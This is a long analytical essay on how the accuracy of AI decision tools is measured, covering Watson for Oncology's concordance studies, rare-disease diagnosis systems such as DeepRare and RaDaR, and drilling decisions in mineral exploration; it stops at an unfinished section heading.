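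Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, a reprint of a 2017 investigation by the medical news site STAT, found that the advice came entirely from Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. IBM's marketing suggested that it came from this literature and thousands of past patients. The reporters watched three of these doctors work with five IBM engineers on bladder cancer. One question was what to recommend when the cancer had persisted through six rounds of chemotherapy. The evidence was so thin that one doctor wondered whether any option deserved a green label, but the group had to give the system an answer.

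A year later STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, internal documents show* (2018) described slides by Andrew Norden, who had been deputy chief health officer of IBM's health division. According to the slides, the training cases were "synthetic", meaning doctors had invented the patients. One or two doctors had trained the system for each type of cancer. In July 2017 the number of cases ranged from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer. IBM had chosen these numbers "without statistical input".

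A statistician would probably have first asked how many doctors wrote the 635 lung cases. Suppose two doctors wrote them, and answers from the same doctor are only slightly more alike than answers from different doctors ($\rho = 0.05$ in the design-effect formula). The 635 cases would then provide about as much evidence of how oncologists in general treat lung cancer as 38 cases from 38 different doctors. Even if the same two doctors wrote thousands more cases, the equivalent number would not rise above 40.

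Memorial Sloan Kettering defended the invented cases. It had started with real patients' records in 2014, but IBM decided that invented cases worked better. Standards of care change quickly, and old records show how doctors used to treat people. Mark Kris, the hospital's lead trainer, told STAT that the guidelines for metastatic lung cancer had recently changed within a week. Invented cases could also cover a wider range of treatments than the hospital's patients had received.

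This is a good argument against copying treatments from old records. In practice, though, Kris called updating the system "a struggle", and Norden's slides also described it as slow to adapt. The invented cases also had no outcomes, so they could show what their authors would prescribe but not whether the treatments worked. They included only the complications their authors thought of. Old records could have helped with that problem, even where their treatments were obsolete, because they show which combinations of illnesses real patients have.

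One example in the slides was a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and severe bleeding. The software recommended chemotherapy and bevacizumab, a drug whose label warns that it can cause fatal bleeding and should not be given to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the recommendation arose during system testing and reached no real patient. STAT found no mention in the documents of harm to patients. The reply is reasonable, since testing is meant to find such errors, but a fixed rule copied from the drug's label would have blocked this recommendation without any training cases.

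### The study in Bengaluru

Most published tests of the system measured concordance, the share of cases in which a tool agrees with doctors. The best known is *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018). It compared the software's advice on 638 breast cancer cases with the decisions of the tumor board, a group of specialists who discuss cases together, at the Manipal Comprehensive Cancer Center in Bengaluru, India. The cases dated from 2014 to 2016, and the software processed all of them in 2016. Treatments might have changed in the meantime, so where the two disagreed, the board reviewed the case again without knowing the software's answer. Concordance after this review was 93%, counting a case as agreement if the software had put the board's choice under either "recommended" or "for consideration".

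Coiera (2018), in *Journal Review*, pointed out that the agreement before the second review was 73%. The board reconsidered only the disagreements, so the figure could not fall. It can rise substantially even if medical knowledge has not changed. If every patient had two equally good treatments, and the board and the software each chose by tossing a coin, they would agree half the time. If the board tossed again wherever they disagreed, agreement would rise to 75%.

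On second review, the Bengaluru board came to agree with the software in roughly 128 of the 172 cases where it had first disagreed. Some of these changes surely reflected new treatments. But the board might also have changed its mind about some of the 466 cases where it had first agreed. If it had moved away from the software's advice in a tenth of them, the final agreement rate would have been 86%.

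Agreement was also higher because the paper counted treatments that the software listed "for consideration" as well as those it recommended outright. The paper did not state how many treatments were usually listed "for consideration", and a long enough list will contain almost any doctor's choice. Coiera counted only the outright recommendations and put first-round agreement at 46%. *A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) found the same gap across studies, with about 82% agreement under the wider definition and 53% under the narrower one.

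The 93% also comes from a somewhat easier task than the hospital's real one. The study left out four types of breast tumor that the software had no training for, which was sensible, but the result doesn't apply to those patients. Two trained cancer doctors also read each record and entered the relevant details by hand, so the result depends partly on their work. Nobody measured whether they would have entered the same case in the same way.

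Norden, a co-author of the Bengaluru paper, said in a 2017 presentation that the concordance studies were "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". In a December 2016 IBM post, *Putting Watson to the Test for Cancer Care*, the company's deputy chief health officer had presented the rise in reported agreement from 73% to 90% as a sign that the software had kept up with the science. For metastatic breast cancer, where agreement was only 45%, the officer's explanation was that "Watson wasn't wrong" and that doctors had often overridden good advice because of a patient's circumstances.

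That explanation may be true. The post describes a patient who wanted the best treatment that would not cause hair loss or nausea before her daughter's wedding. A doctor who chose a gentler drug for her would have a good reason to disagree with the software, because its advice did not take her goal into account. But if agreement counts in the software's favor and disagreement does not count against it, the comparison cannot show that the software is wrong.

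### What 93% agreement can mean

Even a perfectly run concordance study would leave the main question open. Suppose each patient has one right treatment, the doctors choose it 80% of the time, and the tool agrees with the doctors in 93 of 100 cases. The tool's accuracy depends on who is right in the other seven:

- If the doctors are right in all seven, the tool is right in 80 − 7 = 73 cases.
- If the tool is right in all seven, it is right in 80 + 7 = 87 cases.

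The tool may therefore be clearly worse than the doctors, clearly better or about the same. Between 13 and 20 of the 93 shared answers are also wrong, and there is no way to tell from the study which ones. At the first-round agreement of 73%, the range for the tool's accuracy is much wider, from 53% to 93%.

Concordance can also rank a worse tool above a better one. If the doctors are right in 80% of cases, a tool that is always right would score only 80%, while one that copied all their decisions, including the mistakes, would score 100%.

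Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. Tupasela and Di Nucci (2020), in *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system*, describe a pilot at Denmark's leading hospital with 31 virtual patients. The software's advice matched Danish practice in about a third of cases, partly matched it in another third and differed completely in the rest. The Danish doctors thought the software gave too much weight to American studies, and the hospital did not buy it. With 31 cases, a one-third match has a 95% interval from about 19% to 50%, so agreement was low even allowing for the small sample. But low agreement doesn't show whether patients would live longer under the software's advice or the doctors'. In other countries, some disagreements had non-medical causes. Researchers in South Korea reported that national insurance did not cover the treatment the software most often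 recommended for breast cancer.

Concordance is more useful where the alternative to the tool is a generalist. Scientific American describes a hospital in Mongolia that had no cancer specialists and followed the software's advice almost every time. If generalists there would choose the right treatment 60% of the time, a tool that is right at least 73% of the time, the worst case in the example above, would be an improvement. Somashekhar and colleagues suggested something similar for centres with few experts.

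This argument holds only if the Indian result carries over to Mongolian patients, the same treatments are available, and the people entering the data are equally skilled. Memorial Sloan Kettering also stressed that the treating physician's judgement remained essential, but a hospital without cancer specialists is the least able to notice a bad recommendation.

### Judging the disagreements

To find out which of two advisers is better, an assessor can ignore the cases where they agree and compare the rest. An IBM-funded study at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand came close to this. *Comparison of an oncology clinical decision-support system's recommendations with actual treatment decisions* (Suwanvecho, Suwanrusme and colleagues, 2021) paired the software's recommendations with treatments that doctors had already chosen without seeing the software's advice. Of the 313 pairs, 166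 were identical. A panel of cancer specialists judged the other 147 without knowing which treatment came from the software.

| Panel's verdict on the 147 differing pairs | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Doctors' choice better | 61 |
| Software's choice better | 37 |
| Equally acceptable | 21 |
| Both unacceptable | 28 |

The 61 include 47 pairs in which only the software's choice was unacceptable, and the 37 include 19 in which only the doctors' choice was. The doctors' treatment was acceptable in 85% of all 313 pairs and the software's in 76%. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 61 to 37 would occur about one time in 50, or slightly more often because some patients contributed more than one pair. In one rejected recommendation, the software again proposed bevacizumab for a lung cancer patient, and the panel objected to the bleeding risk and the cost.

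This is much better evidence than a concordance rate, and it counts against replacing these doctors with the software. But it is still a comparison with expert opinion. "Acceptable" meant consistent with the hospital's own practices, which favored its doctors. The panel also met in 2019 to judge treatments from 2017 and 2018, and Suwanvecho and colleagues suspect that some of the 28 pairs in which both treatments were judged unacceptable had gone out of date.

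The product was meant to advise doctors, so the most relevant test compares doctors who use it with doctors who don't. Suwanvecho and colleagues recommend that comparison, followed by studies of patients' long-term health. They also cite a study of high-risk breast cancer in which the software changed 5% of a tumor board's decisions and raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 89% to 97%. This result is promising, but it doesn't establish that patients did better.

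Outcome studies would have been difficult with only 5% of decisions changed. Suppose 80% of patients normally survive five years, and each changed decision raises that patient's chance by ten percentage points. Average survival then rises by only half a point, and a trial would need about 100,000 patients in each group to detect it reliably. A trial restricted to patients for whom the tool would change the decision would need only about 200 per group, because survival would be 80% in one group and 90% in the other. The hospitals would have to screen about 8,000 patients to find them. Doctors would record their plan before seeing the tool's advice, and where both treatments were defensible, the trial would assign the patient to one at random. A silent trial, in which the tool runs on live cases but doctors never see its output, could establish beforehand how often the tool and the doctors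 disagree.

Martin Kohn, a former chief medical scientist at IBM Research, recommended starting with a narrower, easier task, such as predicting whether a patient would react badly to a specific drug. "I was told I didn't understand," he recalled in *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?* (Lohr, 2021). Bad reactions usually appear far sooner than differences in survival, and nobody needs a panel to decide the right answer.

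By 2017 IBM also had a commercial reason to avoid a demanding test. Norden said in his slides that sophisticated customers would want prospective evidence about costs, quality and adherence to guidelines, and that the system was unlikely to improve any of them. But IBM was already selling it around the world, and he warned that a rigorous study could embarrass the company or seriously damage its business. In public he rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the system, comparing it to requiring a randomized trial of parachutes. The comparison fails because the outcome without a parachute is obvious, whereas most of these patients would have received a specialist's treatment without the system.

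IBM called STAT's 2018 report "not an accurate or timely representation", according to *Some Cancer Treatment Recommendations From IBM's Watson Were Unsafe, Report Finds* (Morris, 2018). IBM said that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products, which had supported the care of more than 84,000 patients, and that recent updates had added national guidelines. But it discontinued Watson for Oncology at the end of 2020. In January 2022 it agreed to sell part of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners, for more than $1 billion according to Bloomberg's *IBM Sells Some Watson Health Assets for More Than $1 Billion* (2022).

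Researchers still compare AI advice with doctors' decisions. *Analysis of large language model decision making* (Buonaiuto, 2026) did so for OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, using the cases of 844 patients with early breast cancer. The model also predicted the results of a genetic test on each patient's tumor, and those predictions could be checked without relying on a doctor's opinion.

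## Rare disease diagnosis: from old case files to new patients

Genetic tests can confirm many rare diseases, so developers of diagnostic tools can often check an answer without relying on doctors' opinions, which IBM could not do with Watson for Oncology. But they struggle to find enough patients with the same disease. A disease is usually defined as rare if fewer than one person in 2,000 has it. More than 7,000 diseases qualify, and together they affect over 300 million people, who often wait more than five years for a diagnosis. A large hospital can have thousands of patients with rare diseases but only one or two with any given disease.

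### How DeepRare works

*An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026), a paper in *Nature*, introduced DeepRare, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the city's Xinhua Hospital. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Agentic System for Rare Disease Diagnosis with Traceable Reasoning*, give the details in a longer version. A language model, DeepSeek-V3 by default, runs the process and calls on more than 40 other tools and sources:

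1. It translates the doctor's notes into terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, a standard vocabulary of more than 18,000 abnormalities.
2. It searches the web, the medical literature, catalogues of rare diseases and a bank of 67,795 earlier cases. Two older diagnostic programs also suggest diseases.
3. If the patient has had genetic sequencing, a program called Exomiser ranks the genetic variants. Exomiser discards variants that are common in the population, estimates how harmful the others are, and compares the diseases linked to each gene with the patient's symptoms.
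4. The language model drafts a list of diseases, looks up each one and tries to rule it out. If none survives, it searches more widely and starts again.

The doctor receives up to five ranked diagnoses with reasons and references.

DeepRare uses published knowledge about each disease and a few similar cases, so it doesn't need to be trained on a hospital's own patients. Averaged over seven public datasets, DeepSeek-V3 ranked the right disease first in 27% of cases on its own and in 57% when used inside DeepRare.

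### Two cases per disease

The main test used 6,401 cases of 2,919 diseases, an average of 2.2 cases per disease. If a disease has two test cases and DeepRare diagnoses both correctly, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that disease is 34% to 100%.

The cases are also spread unevenly across diseases. One collection has 624 cases of 74 diseases, while another has 2,283 cases of 2,150 diseases. The larger one comes from a database that links genes, diseases and symptoms, so its entries may resemble textbook descriptions more than individual patients.

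Zhao and colleagues report that DeepRare's first choice was right more than 80% of the time for 31.8% of the diseases with ten or fewer cases. If a disease has five cases or fewer, the tool must get every one right to exceed 80%. A tool with a 40% chance of being right about any patient would do so for 40% of the diseases with a single case. The figure therefore doesn't show that DeepRare is reliable on a third of these diseases.

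Accuracy per disease would be of limited use to a doctor, who doesn't yet know which disease the patient has. The doctor needs to know the accuracy for similar patients, and a pooled figure provides that only if the test cases resemble the clinic's patients. DeepRare's first choice was right in 73% of the 624-case collection but in only 29% of 1,875 cases from a Boston hospital. The headline figure of 57% also gives all seven public datasets equal weight, so the 40 cases in the smallest count as much as the 2,283 in the largest. Counting every case equally lowers it to 44% and shrinks DeepRare's lead over the second-best method from 24 percentage points to about 15.

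### DeepRare against Exomiser

The researchers had data on both symptoms and genetic sequencing for 330 patients at two hospitals. The table shows how often each method ranked the right disease first.

| Hospital | Patients | DeepRare, symptoms only | Exomiser, symptoms and genes | DeepRare, symptoms and genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xinhua (Shanghai) | 168 | 39.9% | 55.9% | 69.1% |
| Hunan Children's | 162 | 33.3% | 58.0% | 63.6% |

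Exomiser is a component of DeepRare, so the comparison measures what the rest of the system adds. At Xinhua, the rest of the system added 22 correct diagnoses, which is hard to attribute to chance. At Hunan, it added nine. If exactly one of the two tools was right for 41 of the Hunan patients, a lead of nine would be a split of 25 to 16, and two equally good tools would differ by at least that much about one time in five. The case bank contains 4,845 earlier Xinhua patients, which may also have contributed to the Xinhua result. At both hospitals, adding the genetic data to DeepRare helped much more than adding the rest of DeepRare to Exomiser.

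Language models without such tools have done worse. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy*, gave seven language models the symptoms of 5,213 published patients with 378 diseases. The best, OpenAI's o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, compared with 35.5% for Exomiser, which also had no genetic data. The language models date from 2023 to early 2025.

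In *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that their model, RaDaR, did better than Exomiser on the same cases. RaDaR is small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers, and it had the right disease among its first five suggestions in 48.2% of cases. But Reese and colleagues had found the right disease among Exomiser's first three suggestions in 46.3% of cases, so RaDaR's lead over Exomiser's first five can be at most two percentage points, unless the two studies scored answers differently. Chen, Zhou and colleagues also trained RaDaR on 49,170 published cases, some of which may also be in the test set.

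In all three papers, the tool that performed best came from a group that helped run the comparison. Reese and several colleagues belong to the Monarch Initiative, which developed Exomiser. Developers know best how to set up their own tool, so it can perform best without bad faith on their part, but a hospital choosing between the tools would want someone else to repeat the tests.

The evidence for combining the methods is more consistent. *LA-MARRVEL* (2026) used a language model to reorder the candidate genes that conventional software had found. This combination outperformed Exomiser in three groups of patients, while a language model alone ranked the right gene first only 12% to 15% of the time.

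### Five doctors and 163 patients

The best-publicised result is that DeepRare outperformed specialists. Zhao and colleagues started with 200 Xinhua cases and removed 37 that physicians considered too poorly documented. Five physicians with at least ten years' experience of rare diseases diagnosed the remaining 163. They could use search engines but not AI. DeepRare's first choice was right in 105 cases, or 64.4%, against an average of 54.6% for the physicians. The correct diagnosis was among DeepRare's first five suggestions in 78.5% of cases, against 65.6% for the physicians.

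The 95% interval for DeepRare's 64.4% runs from 57% to 71%. The physicians' average is below that range, but it is uncertain too. If we treat the two results as separate samples of 163, the interval for the difference runs from −1 to 20 percentage points. The true interval is probably somewhat narrower, because DeepRare and the physicians diagnosed the same patients.

That calculation covers only the uncertainty from the choice of patients. The choice of physicians adds more, because there were only five. If their individual scores had a standard deviation of eight points, the average for specialists like them would be uncertain by about ten points in either direction. The result is good evidence that DeepRare can compete with these five physicians on this task, but weaker evidence that it beats specialists in general.

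The task was also unusual for a doctor. Both sides saw only the standard symptom terms, and Xinhua patients had four terms on average. In a clinic, a doctor can examine the patient, ask questions and read the full notes. Chen and colleagues' tests at three other Chinese hospitals suggest that the missing information matters a great deal. These are the shares of patients whose disease was among the first five suggestions:

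| Hospital | RaDaR, full notes | RaDaR, symptom terms only | DeepRare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peking Union | 67% | 35% | 32% |
| Xuanwu | 73% | 29% | 37% |
| Xijing | 84% | 56% | 63% |

RaDaR beat DeepRare by 21 to 35 points when it had the full notes, but with only the symptom terms, it lost to DeepRare at two of the three hospitals. Most of its advantage therefore seems to come from the notes. The physicians in the DeepRare study might have gained as much from the notes.

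### What the misses had in common

Three specialists reviewed 200 cases in which the right disease was not among DeepRare's first five suggestions:

| Main problem | Cases |
|---|---|
| Gave too much or too little weight to some symptoms | 82 |
| Chose a disease that looks the same from the symptoms | 77 |
| Chose a different disease with a related cause | 31 |
| Got a medical fact wrong | 5 |
| Misused the evidence it had found | 5 |

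More than half of the misses were therefore close to the right answer. For example, DeepRare often confused CTCF-related disorder with Cornelia de Lange syndrome, which a genetic test can tell apart. If the doctor sequences the patient's genes next, such a miss may do little harm. Overlooking a disease that needs immediate treatment would be much worse.

The review can guide improvements, but it doesn't help a doctor recognise when DeepRare is wrong about a new patient. The references don't help much either, because a wrong diagnosis can evidently come with good ones. Ten specialists checked the references for 180 cases and judged 95.4% to be reliable and relevant, although DeepRare's first choice is wrong in about half of all cases.

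A tool's confidence might provide the missing warning. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a tool could answer only the cases it is most confident about and leave the rest to a doctor. If a tool is right in a share $p$ of all cases and answers a share $c$ of them, its accuracy on the answered cases cannot exceed $p/c$. Eight small language models were right in at most 4.6% of cases of ultra-rare diseases, those affecting fewer than ten people per million. Even if such a model were always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, its accuracy on the 10% of cases it was most confident about would be at most 46%.

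Stronger tools can pass this test but still need a useful measure of confidence. When Exomiser used only symptoms, the score of its top candidate did not reliably show whether that candidate was correct. The gap between its first and second scores was a better guide, but even in the 10% of ultra-rare cases with the largest gap, the top candidate was right only 29% of the time, compared with 13% overall.

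The gap can also fail to show that the right disease isn't on the list, which is the most important warning. If a patient matches every known disease poorly, all the scores may be low, but subtracting one from another removes that information. Jiang and colleagues confirmed the problem in a different task, where the goal was to find scientific abstracts relevant to a claim. When they removed the right abstracts, the gap was the worst of three signals for detecting that nothing suitable remained.

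Researchers discover about 260 to 280 rare genetic diseases a year, so clinics will see patients whose disease has not yet been described. DeepRare's published procedure does not provide for these patients. If the system rules out every candidate disease, it keeps searching until it finds one it does not rule out.

### Could DeepRare have seen the answers?

Leakage could occur if the language model read a published test case during training, if a web search finds the original report, or if the case bank contains a nearly identical patient. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 15 studies, including DeepRare's. They rated all 19 results in their analysis at high risk of bias, and possible leakage was a concern in 18. One model in the review was right 47.6% of the time on diseases in its training data but 7.0% of the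 time on others.

Zhao and colleagues removed exact copies of the test cases from DeepRare's case bank, but close matches remained, and they helped a lot on some datasets. Access to the bank raised the accuracy of the language model GPT-4o from 35% to 70% on the 624-case collection, but made no difference on 88 patients from a German clinic. Looking up similar patients is legitimate, and doctors do it too, but the higher score applies only to new patients who resemble someone in the bank.

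The private records from Xinhua provide a cleaner test because neither the model's training text nor a web search should contain them, and because the researchers put earlier patients' records in the bank and tested on recent ones. DeepRare's first choice was right in 58% of the 975 test cases. It was right for 37% of the 153 patients whose diseases did not appear in the bank, with an interval from 30% to 45%.

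The missing precedents probably explain only a small part of that drop. The accuracy of DeepSeek-V3 on its own, without a case bank, also fell from 42% to 26% on the same patients, so their diseases must have been harder to diagnose. For a patient with an unfamiliar disease, 37% is still a better estimate of DeepRare's accuracy than 57%.

### Predictions from ten patients

A rare-disease clinic may want to predict how a patient will fare as well as diagnose the disease. Conventional prediction methods usually need data from hundreds of past patients, but a language model may need fewer because it already has some medical knowledge.

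In *Performance of Large Language Models vs Conventional Machine Learning*, Bigan and Dufour (2026) tested this idea with three datasets on deaths from sepsis, the spread of stomach cancer and types of acute leukemia. They gave GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.3 the records of 10, 20 or 50 patients with known outcomes, then asked for a prediction about another patient. For comparison, they trained five conventional methods on the same records. To avoid leakage, they used only datasets published after the language models' training data ended.

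The language models did better on average with fewer than 50 training patients. With only ten, they reached AUCs between 0.78 and 0.94. The descriptions of the measurements were essential, which supports the idea that the models used medical knowledge and didn't just find patterns in the numbers.

The result is encouraging, though Bigan and Dufour work for TinyPred, a company in this field. None of the three tasks concerned a rare disease with little published research, about which a language model would know less. Bigan and Dufour also needed 400 other patients to measure the accuracy of each prediction method. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of cases needed for training without reducing the number needed for testing. A clinic with 20 patients could use the method but could not measure its accuracy nearly as precisely.

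### Trying a tool on new patients

Few tools have been tested on new patients. *Machine Learning, Large Language Models, and Multimodal AI* (2026) reviewed 81 studies of AI for diagnosing rare diseases in children. Only 21 of them (25.9%) included external validation, and 12 (14.8%) had a prospective component. Nguyen and colleagues found no prospective clinical validation in any of the 15 studies of language models they examined.

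The safest first step is a silent trial, in which the hospital stores the tool's suggestions with their dates without showing them to clinicians. When a genetic test later confirms a diagnosis, researchers compare it with the stored suggestions. Leakage of the diagnosis into the tool's input is almost impossible, because nobody knew the diagnosis when the tool made its prediction.

Undiagnosed patients make a tool's accuracy harder to measure because there is no confirmed diagnosis to check its answer against. Suppose a clinic enrols 200 patients, 80 eventually get a diagnosis, and the tool was right about 48 of them. Its accuracy among the 80 diagnosed patients is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 70%. Its accuracy across all 200 could be anywhere from 24% to 84%, depending on how many of the other 120 it got right.

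Chen and colleagues approximated a silent trial with old records. They replayed the hospital visits of 113 patients in order and checked when RaDaR first listed the right disease among up to ten suggestions. In 61% of cases it did so before the doctors had recorded any suspicion of the disease, and the average lead was 1.9 months. The patients had waited an average of 46 months from their first symptoms, including 40 months before they reached the specialist hospital. A tool for general practitioners might therefore save more time, but it would have to be used on many patients who have no rare disease.

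Zhao and colleagues built an extra module to flag patients likely to have a rare disease. In a test group where 20% had a rare disease, 84% of the patients it flagged had one. If 1% of a general practice's patients had a rare disease and the error rates stayed the same, about 17% of flagged patients would have one.

After a silent trial, a few doctors can start to use the tool under close supervision. DECIDE-AI is a reporting guideline for this early live evaluation, which comes before larger clinical trials, according to *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026). It lists what researchers should report but doesn't set how well a tool must perform before they may begin. A hospital has to set that threshold itself, preferably before it sees the silent trial's results. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes a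 similar staged deployment, in which the AI first only flags problems, then makes recommendations that people review, and finally takes limited actions itself. The paper offers no data on whether the stages work.

Chen and colleagues have partly completed this second step for RaDaR. They randomly assigned 84 physicians from 28 hospitals to diagnose five written cases using either internet search alone or internet search plus RaDaR. Among the 76 who finished, accuracy was 21 percentage points higher with RaDaR. But the physicians did not see patients in person. The test also covered only about 15 cases, five for each of three specialties, and adding more physicians would not make those cases more varied.

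Doctors can already use DeepRare as a web application, although it lacks the evidence that would normally come before such wide access. Global Genes' *AI System Has Potential to Shorten Rare Disease Diagnostic Odyssey* (2026) reports that DeepRare's developers acknowledge it needs more validation in a range of clinics.

### Seven tests for porphyria

Even a prospective test may reveal little, as one search for undiagnosed patients with acute hepatic porphyria shows. This group of treatable genetic diseases can cause severe abdominal pain. Diagnosis takes 15 years on average, according to *Reducing diagnostic delays in Acute Hepatic Porphyria using electronic health records data* (2023). The study had only 72 confirmed cases for training, from two California medical centres.

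*Clinical study applying machine learning to detect a rare disease* (2022) describes an attempt to find people with undiagnosed porphyria. Researchers trained a model on 205,571 health records from one medical centre, of which only 30 belonged to known porphyria patients. They used it to identify 22 people who had classic symptoms but had never been tested for the disease, and offered them a urine test through their own doctors. Seven accepted, and none had porphyria.

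Seven negative tests are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 35%, so they are weak evidence of failure. Because the urine test is simple and the disease is treatable, finding one patient in every 20 people tested might be well worth the effort. At that rate, the researchers would have a 70% chance of finding nobody in seven tests, and about a one-in-three chance even if they tested all 22 people. They would have needed 59 negative tests to rule out that rate with 95% confidence.

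A search across several hospitals could reach that number if they agreed beforehand on whom to test. Newer tools may also flag more suitable patients. *RESCUE* (Liu, Geltzeiler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of language models that searches a hospital's entire electronic records for patients with possible rare diseases.

### Federal rules and small groups

Two US federal measures are relevant to the evidence for such tools. Bellibatlu and colleagues cite a 2021 action plan from the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The action plan introduced change-control plans, in which developers of adaptive AI specify in advance how the software may change. A 2024 rule from the federal health IT office requires decision aids to show clinicians their inputs, their logic and their performance in different patient groups.

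Performance by group is the hardest of these to supply for a rare-disease tool. With two test cases per disease, separate accuracy figures would be almost meaningless. A developer could combine related diseases into groups of perhaps 100 cases, but the average might then hide a disease that the tool always misses. Listing the number of test cases for each disease beside the group's accuracy would at least show doctors where there is little evidence.

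## Mineral exploration: testing predictions by drilling

Explorers use AI both to predict where metal lies and to choose where to drill next. A mining company can check what lies under a site by drilling, whereas a clinic may never learn whether a suggested diagnosis was right. But drilling is expensive. Not Boring's *Earth AI*, a 2024 essay by an investor in the exploration company of that name, puts the usual contractor's bill at around half a million dollars and the wait at up to six months.

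### Learning from known deposits

A prospectivity model divides a map into cells and scores each cell's chance of containing a deposit. Its inputs are measurements such as local gravity, magnetism and soil chemistry. The model uses historical records of known deposits to find combinations of measurements that distinguish the cells containing them. These records may contain very few deposits. *Korzhinskii-Net* (2026) tested a model on six Russian ore provinces and excluded another because it had only two usable deposit cells.

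The records also contain few reliable examples of barren ground. Most cells have no known deposit because nobody has drilled there, and a hole a few inches wide reveals little about the rock 200 metres away. *GFM4MPM* (2024) therefore treats unlabelled cells as unknown and ranks them by their similarity to known deposits. *GeoCFM* (2026) explains that other models often treat some unlabelled cells as barren.

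This mislabels some deposits, but if only 1% of unexplored cells contain one, only about 1% of these "barren" examples are wrong. A bigger problem is that explorers prefer ground that is accessible or already looks promising. For a cell with measurements $x$, the records reflect two probabilities multiplied together:

$$P(\text{known deposit}\mid x) = P(\text{deposit}\mid x)\times P(\text{found}\mid \text{deposit}, x)$$

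Suppose explorers have found 80% of the deposits near roads but only 10% of those far from them. If the inputs indicate how accessible a cell is, the model will score a cell near a road eight times as high as a remote cell with equally good geology. This mistake would improve the model's results in a test on known deposits, because those deposits come from the same uneven search.

### Holding out whole regions

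The usual way to test a model is to hold out a random fifth of the samples. In geology, the training data often includes a neighbouring sample from the same body of rock as a held-out one, so the model can succeed by recognising that rock. The remedy for this form of leakage is to hold out whole regions.

*Credal Wrapper for Uncertainty Modelling in Sparse Geological Data* (Jeevankumar, Sultana and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference on 9,473 drill-hole samples from South Australia. The models used the concentrations of nine elements to classify each sample as one of six rock types. Each score below is the accuracy averaged over the six types, so guessing would give about 17%.

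| Model | Random samples held out | Whole regions held out |
|---|---|---|
| Single neural network | 62.0% | 39.8% |
| Network with random connections switched off (dropout) | 61.9% | 42.6% |
| Bayesian neural network | 59.6% | 43.1% |

The single network lost about half its advantage over guessing. The ranking also reversed, although three-point gaps may be noise. Identifying rock types is a different task from finding deposits, so a prospectivity model might lose more or less than this.

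Which test is fairer depends on where the company will drill. If it plans to fill gaps between existing holes, the random split may be close to the real task. If it is entering a new district, only the regional test is relevant.

The choice of barren examples can also distort a score. *Korzhinskii-Net* takes them from a ring around each known deposit, because cells next to a deposit share information with it and distant cells are too easy to distinguish from it.

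One common way to flag unreliable predictions is to train several models on resampled data and treat disagreement between them as a warning. Jeevankumar and colleagues describe how this can fail. If no survey has sampled the barren granite beside an ore body, every model extends the ore into the granite, so the models agree but are all wrong. In a simulated landscape, retrained models tended to disagree more where their errors were larger (a rank correlation of 0.76). But the errors they shared were concentrated at the edges of densely drilled ground, where a company trying to extend a deposit would drill next.

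### KoBold's method

KoBold Metals, a Californian company founded in 2018, explores for copper, nickel, cobalt and lithium. *AI Hunts for Hidden Minerals*, by its founders (Goldman and House, 2023), describes a search for nickel in northern Quebec. Machine learning first helped the company choose 800 square kilometres of land. Geologists then sampled rocks both where the models predicted nickel and where the predictions were most uncertain, and data scientists retrained the models on each day's results.

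A helicopter next measured how well the ground conducted electricity, because the target ores are good conductors. Infinitely many arrangements of underground rock could produce the same readings. Explorers usually settle on one best estimate, but KoBold calculates probabilities for the number of conductive bodies and their depth, orientation and conductivity. It then looks for the measurement that would narrow these possibilities most.

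KoBold developed this last step with researchers at Stanford University and calls it "efficacy of information". *Bayesian deep learning integration of geophysical and drilling data for 3D prediction* (2026) summarises a version by the Stanford geoscientist Jef Caers and colleagues. They generate many plausible models of the subsurface and simulate drilling each candidate hole in every model. They then rank the holes by how much they expect each one to reduce uncertainty about quantities such as tonnage.

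### What one hole is worth

Reducing uncertainty is useful to a company only if it might change a decision. The value of information measures this directly. If $o$ is the result of a hole, $a$ is an action such as building a mine, and $V$ is the profit, then

$$\text{VOI} = \sum_o P(o)\,\max_a E[V\mid a,o] \;-\; \max_a E[V\mid a]$$

The first term is the expected profit if the company sees the result before acting, and the second is the expected profit if it acts now. A hole is worth drilling if the difference exceeds its cost.

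Suppose geologists have two hypotheses about a layer of copper ore. If it continues under a mining company's land, a mine there would earn $100 million. If a fault cuts it off, the mine would lose $50 million. The geologists give the first hypothesis a 30% chance. Building without drilling would lose $5 million on average (0.3 × 100 − 0.7 × 50), so the company would not build and would earn nothing.

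A hole in the disputed ground has an 80% chance of hitting copper if the layer continues and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a hit is 31%. A hit would raise the probability that the layer continues to 77%, and building the mine would then be worth about $66 million on average. A miss would lower the probability to 9%, and the company would not build the mine. The hole is therefore worth 31% of $66 million, or about $20.5 million, which is far more than it costs.

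Suppose the company could instead drill at the edge of the known ore, where the chance of copper is 90% under both hypotheses. That hole is almost three times as likely to succeed, but its value as a test is zero because neither result would change the odds between the hypotheses. A company that wants a high hit rate would still choose it.

The efficacy of information can differ from its value. If a failed mine in this calculation would lose only $2 million, the company should build it whether the first hole hit or missed. The hole would then be worth nothing, even though it would reduce uncertainty as much as before.

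### When every hypothesis is wrong

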